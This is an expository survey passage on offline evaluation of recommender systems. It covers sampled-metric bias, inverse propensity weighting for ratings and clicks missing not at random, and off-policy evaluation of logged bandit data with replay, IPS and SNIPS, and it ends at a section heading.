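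Suppose a catalogue has 10,000 items and a model ranks the held-out item 100th, so its recall@10 is 0. Of the other 9,999 items, 99 rank above it, so a randomly sampled negative outranks it with probability $99/9{,}999$, or about 1%. In a sample of 100 negatives, about one should outrank it, which would put it second. It misses the top ten only if at least ten negatives outrank it, and the chance of that is less than one in ten million. The sampled recall@10 is therefore almost always 1.

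In general, if $r$ is the item's true rank among $n$ items and the researcher draws $m$ negatives with replacement, its rank in the sample is

$$\tilde r = 1+\text{Binomial}\!\left(m,\ \frac{r-1}{n-1}\right).$$

By this formula, even an item ranked 1,000th would be a top-10 hit about 45% of the time. With 100 negatives, the test roughly measures whether the item is in the top tenth of the catalogue.

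Sampling does harm mainly because it raises some models' scores more than others. Krichene and Rendle show this in *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation (Extended Abstract)*, using three imaginary recommenders, five test cases and 99 negatives.

| Recommender | True ranks of the five held-out items | Recall@10, full catalogue | Recall@10, sampled | NDCG, full catalogue | NDCG, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
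| A | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.150 | 0.724 |
| B | 40, 40, 8437, 9266, 4482 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.122 | 0.444 |
| C | 212, 2, 743, 5342, 1548 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.208 | 0.460 |

Only C puts a relevant item where a user might see it, but A scores best on both sampled measures. Averaging over more samples does not help, because the error is systematic. One measure, the area under the ROC curve (AUC), does keep the models in the right order on average. It is the chance that a relevant item ranks above a random irrelevant one. But AUC counts a move from 101st to 100th place as much as a move from second to first. With a single sampled negative, every other measure either orders models as AUC does or cannot separate them.

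The full paper, *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation*, reports the same failure with real models on a million MovieLens ratings. Of three recommenders, the one with the lowest recall@10 over the full catalogue had the highest recall@10 with 100 sampled negatives. It rarely ranked a held-out film very low, but it put fewer in the top ten than the others did. The uncorrected scores ordered the two weaker recommenders correctly only with more than 1,000 negatives, about a third of the catalogue.

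Krichene and Rendle recommend avoiding sampling, or at least correcting for it. Their simplest correction scales the sampled rank back up to the size of the catalogue:

$$\hat r = 1+\frac{(n-1)(\tilde r-1)}{m}.$$

In the example with 10,000 items and 100 negatives, the correction changes a sampled rank of 2 to about 101, so only items that beat every negative count as top-10 hits. The item ranked 100th still counts as a hit about 37% of the time. This is better than the nearly 100% without the correction, but the correction is crude. More elaborate versions reduce the error further but add more random variation.

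### Is the full catalogue the right standard?

Krichene and Rendle treat the full-catalogue score as correct. *Candidate Set Sampling for Evaluating Top-N Recommendation* disputes this, because the full-catalogue score comes from the same selective log and counts every unrecorded item as irrelevant. A sampled score that differs from it might therefore be closer to the score on complete data.

This defence is harder to apply to uniformly drawn negatives, because they add to the advantage of popular items. If 1% of items attract half of all interactions, about half of the held-out items come from that 1%, but only about one in 100 uniform negatives does. A model that ranked items only by popularity would then put the held-out item in the top 10 in at least half of the test cases. Sampling negatives in proportion to their popularity makes about half of them popular too, so popularity alone no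 longer identifies the held-out item.

Experiments on MovieLens and Yahoo! R3 support this reasoning. With uniform negatives, recommenders that favour popular items kept high scores as the sample grew, while the others' scores fell. With popularity-weighted negatives, all scores fell similarly.

The same paper then simulated complete preferences, using Tian and Ekstrand's method, to compare each test's scores with the true ones. The full-catalogue test underestimated NDCG for every recommender. Both kinds of sampling came closer, and uniform sampling came closest, although the paper recommends popularity weighting and calls for more work on this result. The evidence for sampling is weaker than it looks, because ranking an item against fewer other items tends to raise its score. This increase can offset the underestimate caused by missing data without making the test any better at choosing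 between models. The simulation could not show which test chooses best, because all the tests put the recommenders in the same order.

Settling the dispute would take a reference from outside the log, such as the random ratings in Yahoo! R3. A researcher could rank many models on that reference and check which way of drawing negatives reproduces the ranking. Parajuli and colleagues made such a comparison in 2026 and found that no sampling design was best everywhere.

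## Weighting held-out interactions by their probability of being observed

Even if a researcher splits a log by date, keeps the least active users and ranks against the whole catalogue, the test set still contains only logged interactions, which depend on what the old recommender showed and what users chose to do. The researcher can use a metric that this selection does not distort, or give more weight to the kinds of interaction that are rarely logged.

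### When recall needs no correction

Steck's *Training and Testing of Recommender Systems on Data Missing not at Random* showed that some measures of top-k accuracy can be correct on average even when ratings are missing not at random (MNAR). *A Generalized Probabilistic Framework and its Variants for Training Top-k Recommender Systems* (Steck and Xin, 2010) gives the condition for recall. A user's relevant ratings, for example five-star ratings, must be missing at random, meaning here that every item the user likes has the same chance of entering the log. The other ratings can be missing for any reason, as long as they are more likely to be missing than the relevant ones.

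Suppose that a user likes $n$ items and that a recommender puts $h$ of them in its top $k$, so the true recall is $h/n$. If the test set contains $m$ of the liked items, and every choice of $m$ is equally likely, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{liked test items in the top }k]=m\cdot\frac{h}{n},$$

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{held-out recall@}k]=\frac{1}{m}\cdot m\cdot\frac{h}{n}=\frac{h}{n}.$$

The calculation does not use ratings of disliked items, so it does not matter how few of them the log contains. The recommender must rank each test item against the whole catalogue, so that the item's rank does not depend on whether the user's opinion of it was logged. Lim, McAuley and Lanckriet use this fact in *Top-N Recommendation with Missing Implicit Feedback* to extend the result to any average over a user's relevant items, provided the model has not trained on those items.

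The earlier log of twos and fives meets the condition because every five has a 0.20 probability of being included. Held-out recall of five-star items would therefore be correct on average for that log, even though the mean absolute error (MAE) ranks the two models in the wrong order.

NDCG does not have this property. Let $D(n)$ be the best possible DCG for a user with $n$ relevant items. Lim and colleagues show that, under the same condition,

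$$\mathbb{E}[\text{NDCG on the log}]=\frac{m}{D(m)}\cdot\frac{D(n)}{n}\cdot\text{NDCG on complete data}.$$

For a user with ten relevant items, the factor is about 0.77 if the test set contains five of them and 0.56 if it contains two. It does not depend on the model, so two models keep their order for any one user. But it differs between users, so an average over many users gives some of them too much influence. In a test on MovieLens, the researchers held out 20% of each user's liked films in one test set and 10% in another. The same model had a recall@10 of 0.0945 on both sets, but its NDCG was 0.372 on the larger and 0.296 on the smaller.

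Steck and Xin acknowledge that nobody can check the condition without complete data, and Lim and colleagues concede that it may be unrealistic. Its most obvious weakness is that people are more likely to come across a film they would like if the film is famous. In Tian and Ekstrand's simulations, held-out recall was right on average when users consumed a random selection of what they liked, but too high when they were more likely to consume popular items. Precision was generally too low in both cases, and more so for a perfect recommender than for a list of the most popular items.

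Steck and Xin's remedy is to weight each relevant item $i$ by $s_i=1/p_i$, where $p_i$ is the chance that a relevant rating of the item enters the log:

$$\text{weighted recall@}k=\frac{\text{sum of } s_i \text{ over relevant test items in the top }k}{\text{sum of } s_i \text{ over all relevant test items}}.$$

In the earlier example of a user who would enjoy five well-known and five obscure films, the test set contained four well-known films and one obscure one. A recommender that listed the well-known films had a recall of 0.8, and one that listed the obscure films had a recall of 0.2. If well-known films enter the test set with probability 0.8 and obscure ones with probability 0.2, weighting each film by the inverse of its probability gives each well-known film a weight of 1.25 and each obscure one a weight of 5. The weights in each group then add up to 5, and both recommenders get the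 correct recall of 0.5.

### Inverse propensity scoring

Schnabel and colleagues apply the same idea to any score that is an average over user-item pairs, including rating error. Another name for the observation probability $p_{ui}$ is the propensity, and their estimate uses inverse propensity scoring (IPS):

$$\hat R_{\text{IPS}}=\frac{1}{U\cdot I}\sum_{(u,i):O_{ui}=1}\frac{\delta_{ui}}{p_{ui}}.$$

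The proof that this is right on average takes one line. The sum over recorded pairs equals a sum over all pairs with $O_{ui}$ as a factor, and the expected value of $O_{ui}$ is $p_{ui}$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat R_{\text{IPS}}]=\frac{1}{U\cdot I}\sum_{u}\sum_{i}\frac{p_{ui}}{p_{ui}}\,\delta_{ui}=R.$$

A pair with a 2% chance of entering the log counts 50 times when it does, which makes up for the 98% of cases in which it does not. The proof requires every pair's probability to be correct and greater than zero, but it does not require pairs to enter the log independently. In a held-out test, $p_{ui}$ is the chance that the pair lands in the test set, so a researcher who holds out 10% of the log must multiply the observation probabilities by 0.1.

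The weights should add up to $U\cdot I$ on average, but in any one log they will not do so exactly. Self-normalised IPS (SNIPS) divides by their actual sum:

$$\hat R_{\text{SNIPS}}=\frac{\sum_{(u,i):O_{ui}=1}\delta_{ui}/p_{ui}}{\sum_{(u,i):O_{ui}=1}1/p_{ui}}.$$

The self-normalized estimator (SNIPS) introduces a small bias but usually reduces variance. It also requires only relative probabilities, because a constant factor in all of them cancels. If all the probabilities are equal, SNIPS is the naive estimate.

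The table shows the results of applying both methods to the 1,000 pairs from the first example. Of these pairs, 800 have a true rating of 2 and enter the log with probability 0.02, and 200 have a true rating of 5 and enter with probability 0.20. Model A predicts 5 for every pair and model B predicts 2. The numbers in brackets are standard deviations over possible logs.

| | True MAE | Naive estimate | IPS | SNIPS |
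|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2.4 | 0.86 | 2.4 (0.59) | 2.38 (0.15) |
| Model B | 0.6 | 2.14 | 0.6 (0.08) | 0.62 (0.15) |

Both corrections put the models in the right order, but the IPS estimate for model A is imprecise. Model A's errors are all on twos, and the log contains only about 16 of them, each with a weight of 50. Adding or removing a single two changes the estimate by 0.15. Model B's errors are on fives, which appear more often in the log and have a weight of only 5.

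If chance puts 12 twos in the log instead of 16, along with the usual 40 fives, IPS gives model A an MAE of 1.8. The weights then add up to 800 instead of 1,000, and dividing by 800 gives the SNIPS estimate of 2.25. SNIPS is less precise than IPS for model B, and it cannot change which model scores better, because it divides both models' totals by the same number. It does give a more accurate value for each model and a narrower spread in the difference between them.

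If pairs enter the log independently, the variance of the IPS estimate is

$$\frac{1}{(U\cdot I)^2}\sum_{u}\sum_{i}\delta_{ui}^2\,\frac{1-p_{ui}}{p_{ui}},$$

so pairs that are unlikely to enter the log and on which the model is badly wrong account for most of it. Holding out only part of the log makes this worse. A 10% test set from the example would contain, on average, 1.6 twos with a weight of 500 each. The standard deviation for model A would be 1.9, and about one test set in five would contain no twos at all. In those cases, both IPS and SNIPS give model A a perfect score. With a hundred times as many pairs, the standard deviations would be a tenth as large, whereas the error of the naive estimate would not shrink.

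A common response to high variance is clipping, which limits how large a weight can be. *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback* (Saito, Yaginuma and colleagues, 2019) recommends clipping for training on clicks and shows that it trades some bias for lower variance. In the example, capping the weights at 20 reduces the standard deviation for model A from 0.59 to 0.24, but also lowers its expected MAE to 0.96, which is still above model B's 0.6. A cap of 10 would lower A's expected MAE to 0.48 and make the worse model look better. Without knowing the true MAE, an evaluator can't tell from the estimates alone which caps keep the models in the right order.

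### Estimating the observation probabilities

A service that chooses at random what to show can record the probabilities it used. When users choose what to rate, the evaluator has to estimate the probability that each rating is observed. Schnabel and colleagues describe two ways to do this.

The naive Bayes estimate assumes that the chance of entering the log depends only on the rating value:

$$P(O=1\mid Y=r)=\frac{P(Y=r\mid O=1)\,P(O=1)}{P(Y=r)}.$$

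Marlin and colleagues calculated this ratio for LaunchCast. It also requires ratings of a random sample of items to estimate $P(Y=r)$, the true share of each rating value.

The other method is logistic regression. It predicts whether a pair is in the log from known facts about the user and the item, such as age group or whether the shop promoted the item:

$$p_{ui}=\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-(w^\top x_{ui}+\beta_i+\gamma_u)\big)}.$$

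Here $x_{ui}$ contains those facts, $w$ contains their weights, and $\beta_i$ and $\gamma_u$ let some items and some users have more ratings than others. The method needs no random ratings, but it assumes that, among pairs with the same known facts, the rating has no effect on whether the pair enters the log. This rules out the kind of selection that the LaunchCast listeners described, except to the extent that the known facts account for it.

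If the estimated probabilities $\hat p_{ui}$ are wrong, the expected value of the IPS estimate is

$$\frac{1}{U\cdot I}\sum_{u}\sum_{i}\delta_{ui}\,\frac{p_{ui}}{\hat p_{ui}}.$$

Each error then counts too much or too little, depending on the ratio of the true probability to the estimated one. Schnabel and colleagues conclude that the estimates do not have to be perfect, only better than assuming that every pair is equally likely to enter the log. This holds in the example, where a five is actually ten times as likely to enter the log as a two, and weighting puts model B ahead on average as long as the estimated ratio is above 2.5. Each model's estimated MAE is more sensitive than the ranking. Overestimating the probability for twos by a factor of two would halve model A's estimated error.

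### Tests with known answers

Schnabel and colleagues tested the estimates on the artificially completed MovieLens data described earlier, which has 1,683 films and known probabilities of each rating being logged. Pairs with a true rating of 4 or 5 were most likely to be logged, and each step below 4 divided that probability by four, so a 1 was 1/64 as likely to be logged as a 4. They scored five sets of predictions with deliberately designed errors over 50 random draws of the log.

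| Predictions | True MAE | Naive | IPS | True DCG@50 | Naive | IPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some ones predicted as fives | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.102 | 30.8 | 153.1 | 30.6 |
| Some fours predicted as fives | 0.026 | 0.173 | 0.026 | 52.0 | 313.5 | 52.0 |
| Every rating one too low, ones predicted as fives | 2.579 | 1.168 | 2.581 | 12.9 | 1.4 | 13.0 |
| Random noise, greatest for low ratings | 1.306 | 0.912 | 1.304 | 24.6 | 54.9 | 24.6 |
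| Only threes and fours | 1.320 | 0.387 | 1.314 | 46.5 | 293.3 | 46.5 |

IPS recovers the true values, including those of the first two sets, which the naive MAE puts in the wrong order. SNIPS does about equally well. It has a smaller standard deviation than IPS for the MAE of the third set (0.012 against 0.031), but no consistent advantage for DCG. The naive DCG is up to six times too high, yet it puts the five sets of predictions in the right order.

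The researchers then replaced the known probabilities with naive Bayes estimates from random samples of varying size. IPS and SNIPS did not do worse than the naive estimate in any condition, and for squared error the estimated probabilities sometimes worked better than the true ones. The test was favourable, however, because the simulated chance of entering the log depended only on the rating value, as naive Bayes assumes. The experiment therefore shows the effect of a small random sample but not of a wrong model of how people choose.

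Real data provide a harder test, though no one knows the true probabilities. Schnabel and colleagues trained matrix factorisation on ratings of items that users had chosen themselves, with and without the weights, and measured the error on ratings of randomly chosen items. The weights can lower that error only if the weighted errors in the log are closer to the errors on all items than the unweighted errors are. The researchers also chose the models' settings using weighted scores on held-out logged ratings, so the results are some evidence that weighted scores can help in choosing between models.

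For Yahoo! R3, they estimated the probabilities by naive Bayes, using 5% of the random ratings. On the other 95%, weighting reduced the mean squared error (MSE) by 48%, from 1.891 to 0.989. The second test used their Coat data. Before rating anything, the paid online workers in that dataset had browsed a simulated shop, with filters and pages of results, to find the coat they most wanted to buy. The researchers estimated the probabilities by logistic regression, using the workers' gender, age group, location and interest in fashion, and each coat's type, colour, intended gender and promotion. Weighting reduced the MSE on the random ratings by 9%, from 1.202 to 1.093.

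The difference fits what is known about the two data sets. Self-chosen and random ratings differ much more on Yahoo! R3 than on Coat, so there was more to correct. The Yahoo! test, unlike the Coat test, also used random ratings to estimate the probabilities.

### Weighting clicks by item counts

Clicks need different weights from ratings. If the probability of a click is the probability of exposure times relevance, $e_{ui}\,r_{ui}$, then a click weighted by $1/e_{ui}$ has an expected value equal to the relevance, $r_{ui}$. Weighting by one over the whole click probability would give every pair an expected value of 1 and erase the difference between good and bad recommendations. The earlier correction for position on the screen also weighted by exposure, dividing each song's clicks by the chance that the user looked at it.

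In *Unbiased Offline Recommender Evaluation for Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2018) illustrate the problem with a catalogue of five popular and seven obscure items. One user likes four of each kind, and has clicked on three of the popular ones and one of the obscure ones. Three recommenders rank the 12 items, and each recommender's score is the average discount, $1/\log_2(\text{rank}+1)$, over the items that the user likes.

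| | Score on all liked items | Score on clicked items |
|---|---|---|
| Recommender 1, which favours popular items | 0.463 | 0.585 |
| Recommender 2, which favours obscure items | 0.463 | 0.340 |
| Recommender 3 | 0.494 | 0.390 |

Recommender 3 has the highest possible score because it ranks the eight liked items first. When scored on the clicks, it falls far behind recommender 1, and recommenders 1 and 2 get very different scores although they are equally good.

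To weight the clicks, one needs the probability that a liked item receives a click, and a log of clicks contains no ratings or random sample from which to estimate it. Yang and colleagues derive it from item counts alone, using three assumptions:

- The probability is the same for every user.
- Users click on everything they like among the items the system shows them, and recommendations do not change their tastes.
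- The chance that the system shows item $i$ is proportional to $(n_i^*)^\gamma$, where $n_i^*$ is the number of clicks on the item in the log.

They take the probability to be proportional to this chance times $n_i$, the unknown number of users who like the item. But the probability must also equal $n_i^*/n_i$, the share of those users who clicked. Setting the two expressions equal and eliminating $n_i$ gives

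$$\hat p_i\propto (n_i^*)^{(\gamma+1)/2}.$$

The unknown constant cancels in SNIPS. To choose $\gamma$, the researchers trained four standard recommenders on each log and counted how often items with a given number of clicks appeared in users' top 50. The average estimate of $\gamma$ was 1.69 for a service that stores scientific articles, 2.67 for a second-hand clothes shop and 1.87 for Amazon books. This assumes that the system that produced the log behaved like the newly trained recommenders.

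On those three data sets, the weighted scores were lower than the ordinary ones for every model, and in some cases the weights reversed the order of two models. The researchers could not tell which order was right, because these data sets have no ratings of randomly chosen items. Yahoo! R3 has such ratings, so there they treated ratings of 4 and 5 as clicks and compared each estimate from self-chosen ratings with the score on the random ones. The weights reduced the error of the estimate by 26% to 38%, depending on the model, the measure and $\gamma$. The weighted recall was still off by about 0.25, compared with about 0.4 without weights. The researchers did not report whether the weights helped to rank the four models.

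When $\gamma$ is greater than 1, as in all of Yang and colleagues' estimates, the formula implies that fewer people like the items with more clicks. At $\gamma=2$, an item with 100 clicks has 1,000 times the observation probability of an item with one click, so dividing clicks by probability implies that only a tenth as many people like it. That is hard to believe, since popularity must depend partly on taste. Steck and Xin's version makes the observation probability depend on the number of people who like an item, which leads to weights of $1/(n_i^*)^{\gamma/(\gamma+1)}$. This exponent never exceeds 1. If it were 1, every item would have the same total weight however many clicks it has, and Steck and Xin consider even that unrealistic. On Yahoo! R3, Yang and colleagues' error kept falling as $\gamma$ rose from 1.5 to 3, so their gain may come more from lowering scores that were too high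 than from accurate probabilities.

Like the stratified test by Jadidinejad and colleagues, weights based on counts do not distinguish popularity due to taste from popularity due to uneven discovery, so they penalise a recommender for suggesting songs that people really prefer.

### Hidden causes and impossible pairs

Weighting corrects only for the causes of selection that the probabilities take into account. Suppose that, of the 200 fives in the example, half belong to songs that the station plays often, which enter the log with probability 0.35, and half to songs that it seldom plays, which enter with probability 0.05. Naive Bayes assigns all of them the average probability, which is still 0.20. Model C is wrong by 3 on the seldom-played fives, model D is wrong by 3 on the often-played fives, and both are exact everywhere else. Both have a true MAE of 0.3, but the weighted estimates are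 0.075 for C and 0.525 for D, because the weights correct for the rating value but not for the bias towards frequently played songs.

Logistic regression can use how often the station plays each song, if the station records it, but not a cause that nobody recorded, such as a friend's recommendation, an example from Schnabel and colleagues. Separate probabilities for each song and rating value would capture more, but estimating them takes more random data. Yahoo! R3 has 1,000 songs and five rating values, so its 54,000 random ratings would give an average of about 11 for each of the 5,000 probabilities.

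Pairs with zero probability of being observed are a worse problem than pairs whose probability is estimated wrongly. Suppose that 300 of the 800 pairs with a true rating of 2 can never enter the log. The expected IPS estimate for model A falls from 2.4 to 1.5, because those pairs contribute nothing, as if the model had made no error on them. SNIPS gives about 2.14, because it treats their average error as equal to that of all the other pairs. No choice of weights can show how the model does on the 300 pairs, because the log has no ratings for them.

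The Coat dataset probably contains user-item pairs that had no chance of being observed. Saito and Nomura, in *Towards Resolving Propensity Contradiction in Offline Recommender Learning*, point out that men in that study did not rate women's coats and women did not rate men's. The logistic formula always returns a probability above zero, so it would assign these pairs small positive values, and its output would not reveal the problem.

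### The propensity contradiction

Saito and Nomura point out a contradiction in the use of IPS for ratings. Researchers need the method because they usually have only selected ratings, yet the studies that show it working estimate the probabilities from random ones. To measure how much this matters, Saito and Nomura trained matrix factorisation on Yahoo! R3 and Coat with different weights and tested it on random ratings. They estimated the probabilities from the log alone in four ways. Three were based on how many ratings each user or item has, and the fourth was a more elaborate relative of logistic regression. The table gives the best of the four results alongside the result with probabilities estimated from 5% of the random ratings.

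| | MSE, Yahoo! R3 | MSE, Coat | NDCG@5, Yahoo! R3 | NDCG@5, Coat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 1.734 | 1.217 | 0.765 | 0.662 |
| IPS, log alone | 1.732 | 1.204 | 0.765 | 0.672 |
| IPS, with random ratings | 1.128 | 1.068 | 0.745 | 0.677 |
| Doubly robust, log alone | 1.745 | 1.211 | 0.759 | 0.679 |
| Doubly robust, with random ratings | 1.044 | 1.076 | 0.763 | 0.676 |

On Yahoo! R3, weights estimated from the log alone made almost no difference, and the three count-based estimates increased the MSE to between 1.81 and 1.87. Weights estimated with the help of random ratings reduced the MSE by 35%, but NDCG@5, which measures ranking quality, was slightly lower than with no weights. As with Marlin's models, much of the reduction in MSE probably came from lower predictions for all songs. A large improvement in rating error therefore does not prove that the weights are good for ranking.

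The doubly robust rows refer to a method that Wang and colleagues proposed for ratings in 2019, which combines the weights with a guess at the model's error on every pair. If $\hat\delta_{ui}$ is that guess, the estimate is

$$\hat R_{\text{DR}}=\frac{1}{U\cdot I}\sum_{u}\sum_{i}\left(\hat\delta_{ui}+O_{ui}\,\frac{\delta_{ui}-\hat\delta_{ui}}{\hat p_{ui}}\right).$$

The guess covers all pairs, and the weighted part corrects it where the log has a rating. The estimate is right on average if either the probabilities or the guesses are right. A rough guess can also reduce the variance. For model A in the example, guessing an error of 2 for every pair lowers the standard deviation of the estimate from 0.59 to about 0.21, while the expected value remains 2.4. The log alone may not provide a good guess, because researchers can learn only from errors on selected ratings. If both the probabilities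 and the guesses are wrong, the estimate is no longer guaranteed to be right on average. In Saito and Nomura's tests on Yahoo! R3, the method did no better than training without weights unless it had random ratings.

Saito (2020), in *Asymmetric Tri-training for Debiasing Missing-Not-At-Random Explicit Feedback*, also found that results depend heavily on the method used to estimate the probabilities, and considers correct estimates almost impossible to obtain on real services. Both this paper and Saito and Nomura's propose training methods that need no probabilities and instead minimise an upper limit on the true error. An upper limit is useful for training, but it can't show which of two finished models is better, because the model with the higher limit may have the lower error.

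The contradiction is greater for evaluation than for training. Five per cent of the random ratings in Yahoo! R3 is 2,700 ratings. If a model's squared errors have a standard deviation of 2, their mean over those ratings has a standard error of about 0.04, which is small enough to distinguish an MSE of 0.989 from one of 1.891 without weights. A small random sample is too noisy to train a recommender, but it may be large enough to test one. Weighted logs are then useful mainly for comparisons that the sample is too small to settle, such as those between two models with similar errors or within a small group of items.

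A researcher with no random ratings can still test how much a comparison depends on the assumed probabilities. Using the Netflix data and counting five-star ratings as relevant, Steck and Xin compared models that treat missing ratings as weak evidence of dislike with models that ignore them. They calculated recall assuming first that relevant ratings were missing at random, then that the chance of seeing one rose in proportion to the film's popularity, and finally that it rose steeply enough to give every film the same total weight. They also repeated the test without the most popular 10% of films. The models that used missing ratings had higher recall in every case when they gave those ratings a suitably small weight. Popularity bias is therefore unlikely to explain the advantage, but all of these scenarios assume that only popularity affects whether a liked film enters the log.

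## Estimating a new recommender's performance from logged impressions

Users' choices about what to rate leave no record of their probabilities, but a service that chooses what to show can calculate the probability of each choice and store it. The log then becomes a list of decisions instead of a sparse matrix of ratings. Each entry has four parts:

- the context $x$, meaning what the service knew at the time, such as the user's history and the time of day
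- the item $a$ that the service showed
- the logging probability $\pi_0(a\mid x)$, the chance that the logging policy would show that item in that context
- the outcome $r$, for example 1 for a click and 0 for no click.

Researchers call this logged bandit data, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine: a player learns what the chosen lever pays and nothing about the others. Off-policy evaluation uses such a log to estimate the value of a target policy $\pi$, which is the average outcome if $\pi$ had made the choices:

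$$V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\,\mathbb{E}[r\mid x,a]\Big].$$

Recall and NDCG have no direct counterpart in a live test, but $V$ is in the same units as the test's results, such as clicks per impression.

Suppose that a service has one slot to fill and two items, and that all users are alike.

| | Item A | Item B | Whole log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging probability | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
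| Impressions | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Clicks | 450 | 80 | 530 |
| Click rate | 5% | 8% | 5.3% |

The log's overall click rate, 5.3%, is the value of the logging policy. A target policy that always shows B has a value of 8%.

### Why the service must store the probability

With identical users, B's click rate can be read straight from the table. Now suppose that half of the visits come from regular users, who click on B 12% of the time, and half from newcomers, who click on it 4% of the time. The logging policy shows B to 18% of the regulars and 2% of the newcomers. B still gets 10% of the impressions, and its value if shown to everyone is still 8%. But the log now contains 900 impressions of B to regulars, with 108 clicks, and 100 to newcomers, with 4 clicks, so B's click rate in the log is 11.2%. Dividing each click by its own logging probability gives the right answer:

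$$\frac{1}{10{,}000}\left(\frac{108}{0.18}+\frac{4}{0.02}\right)=8\%.$$

Dividing by the average probability, 0.1, gives 11.2% again.

On a real service, the probability of an impression may depend on hundreds of features, on a model that the service has since retrained, and on rules such as a daily limit on messages. Storing it takes one number per impression. Reconstructing it later can lead to large errors, as Li (2026) shows in *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* This benchmark covers rules that give a fixed share of people a treatment, such as a special offer, so each decision has only two options. Li simulated the logging policies and so knew the exact probabilities. IPS was off by more than 10% in 6.3% of the test conditions with the exact probabilities, and in 37% to 63% with probabilities estimated from the log, depending on the estimation method.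 Li notes that these logging policies were hard to reconstruct and that a simpler one would cause fewer problems.

### Replay on a random log

The simplest estimator needs a log in which the service chose items uniformly at random. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010) sketched it as an alternative to simulators, which introduce bias through their modelling assumptions. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) developed it in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*. The method, known as replay, goes through the log one impression at a time:

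1. Run the new algorithm on the context of the next impression.
2. If it picks the item that the service showed, keep the impression, count its outcome and let the algorithm learn from it.
3. If it picks another item, skip the impression and leave the algorithm unchanged.
4. At the end, divide the clicks by the number of impressions kept.

With $K$ items, the two choices match with probability $1/K$, whatever the context and whatever the algorithm picks, so skipping mismatches does not favour any type of user or item. Li and colleagues prove that the kept impressions have the same distribution as those from running the algorithm live, if visits are independent and the mix of users and items is stable. Replay discards all but $1/K$ of the log.

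Replay can give the wrong estimate if the logging was not uniform. In the first example, a target policy that shows A to half of the visitors and B to the other half has a value of 6.5%. On the 90/10 log, replay would keep about 4,500 impressions of A, with 225 clicks, and 500 of B, with 40 clicks, giving an estimate of 5.3%. Li and colleagues note that one can adapt the method to other randomised logs by discarding more impressions.

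Replay can also evaluate a system that learns from its own recommendations, because the algorithm updates during the replay. But a single run may not be typical. Li and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that settles on one of two items after its first visitor and never changes. If one item always gets a click and the other never does, each run gives a click rate of 100% or 0%, though the average across runs is 50%. Repeating the replay helps, but using more data in a single run does not.

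Li and colleagues tested replay on the Today module of Yahoo's front page, which highlighted one news article. For ten days in November 2009, the site showed a randomly chosen share of visitors articles picked at random from a pool of about 20. This produced about 40 million events, and replaying a single policy would keep about two million of them. Over the same period, another group of visitors saw the article with the highest estimated click rate, and the site updated its estimates every five minutes. Li and colleagues replayed that policy on the random log. The replay estimates closely matched the live click rates for individual articles and for the whole policy on each day.

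In the live data, visitors in the second group often saw the same winning article several times and became less likely to click, so the researchers counted repeated views as one.

In a further test, three learning algorithms ran live, and unlogged business rules sometimes forced the site to show a certain article. Li and colleagues calculated the ratio of the replay estimate to the live click rate for each algorithm. If the rules affected all algorithms alike, the ratios would agree on each day, and a line fitted to one algorithm's daily ratios against another's would have a slope of 1. The slope was 1.019 over 16 days for a method that picked the most popular article overall and one that picked the most popular article within each of 18 user groups. It was 1.113 over 18 days for the first method and a more personalised one. Li and colleagues conclude that replay compares algorithms reliably,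 but a mismatch of about a tenth could matter, because three common algorithms in another of their experiments had replay estimates only 4% to 5% apart.

### Inverse propensity scoring for policies

Replay keeps or drops each impression. IPS instead gives it a weight, which lets it use any log with known probabilities:

$$\hat V_{\text{IPS}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i r_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i)}.$$

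The logging policy shows item $a$ with probability $\pi_0$, and the target policy shows it with probability $\pi$. Multiplying by the weight $\pi/\pi_0$ corrects for this difference, so the estimate is right on average if the logging policy had some chance of showing every item that the target policy might show.

In the example, a policy that always shows B gives every logged impression of B a weight of $1/0.1=10$ and every impression of A a weight of zero. The IPS estimate is $80\times 10/10{,}000=8\%$. Its standard error is about 0.9 percentage points, while a live test of the policy on 10,000 impressions would have a standard error of 0.27 percentage points. Matching the live test's precision would take about 11 times as many logged impressions.

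SNIPS again divides by the sum of the weights:

$$\hat V_{\text{SNIPS}}=\frac{\sum_i w_i r_i}{\sum_i w_i}=\frac{800}{10{,}000}=8\%.$$

IPS and SNIPS differ when the log contains more or fewer impressions of B than expected. Suppose the log happens to contain 1,050 impressions of B instead of the expected 1,000, with 84 clicks and 966 non-clicks. IPS then estimates that 8.4% of impressions lead to a click and 96.6% do not, which adds up to 105%. SNIPS gives 8% and 92%. SNIPS is only slightly more precise for clicks on B, with a standard error of 0.86 points instead of 0.89, because clicks are rare. It is much more precise for common outcomes such as non-clicks, where its standard error is still 0.86 points, compared with 2.9 for IPS.

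If the log is uniformly random and the target policy always picks the same item in a given context, SNIPS and replay give the same estimate, because every matching impression has the weight $K$, which cancels.

### Effective sample size

The effective sample size gives a rough idea of how much of the log an estimate really uses:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

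The policy that always shows B has an effective sample size of $10{,}000^2/(1{,}000\times 10^2)=1{,}000$, so SNIPS is about as precise as a live test with 1,000 impressions. The effective sample size is 3,600 for a policy that shows each item half the time and 9,000 for one that always shows A. A log's usefulness therefore depends on the policy being evaluated as well as on the log's length. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) reports a simulation in which 1,000 impressions from a logging policy that favoured promising items were as useful as 100,000 uniformly random ones.

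The squared weights in the denominator also bound the variance of IPS. Chapagain (2026) shows in *CASP* that, for outcomes between 0 and $M$, the variance is at most $M^2/n$ times the average squared weight. In the example that average is 10, so the standard error is at most 3.2 points. The actual standard error is 0.9 points because most outcomes are zero.

### Clipped weights and the Bing experiment

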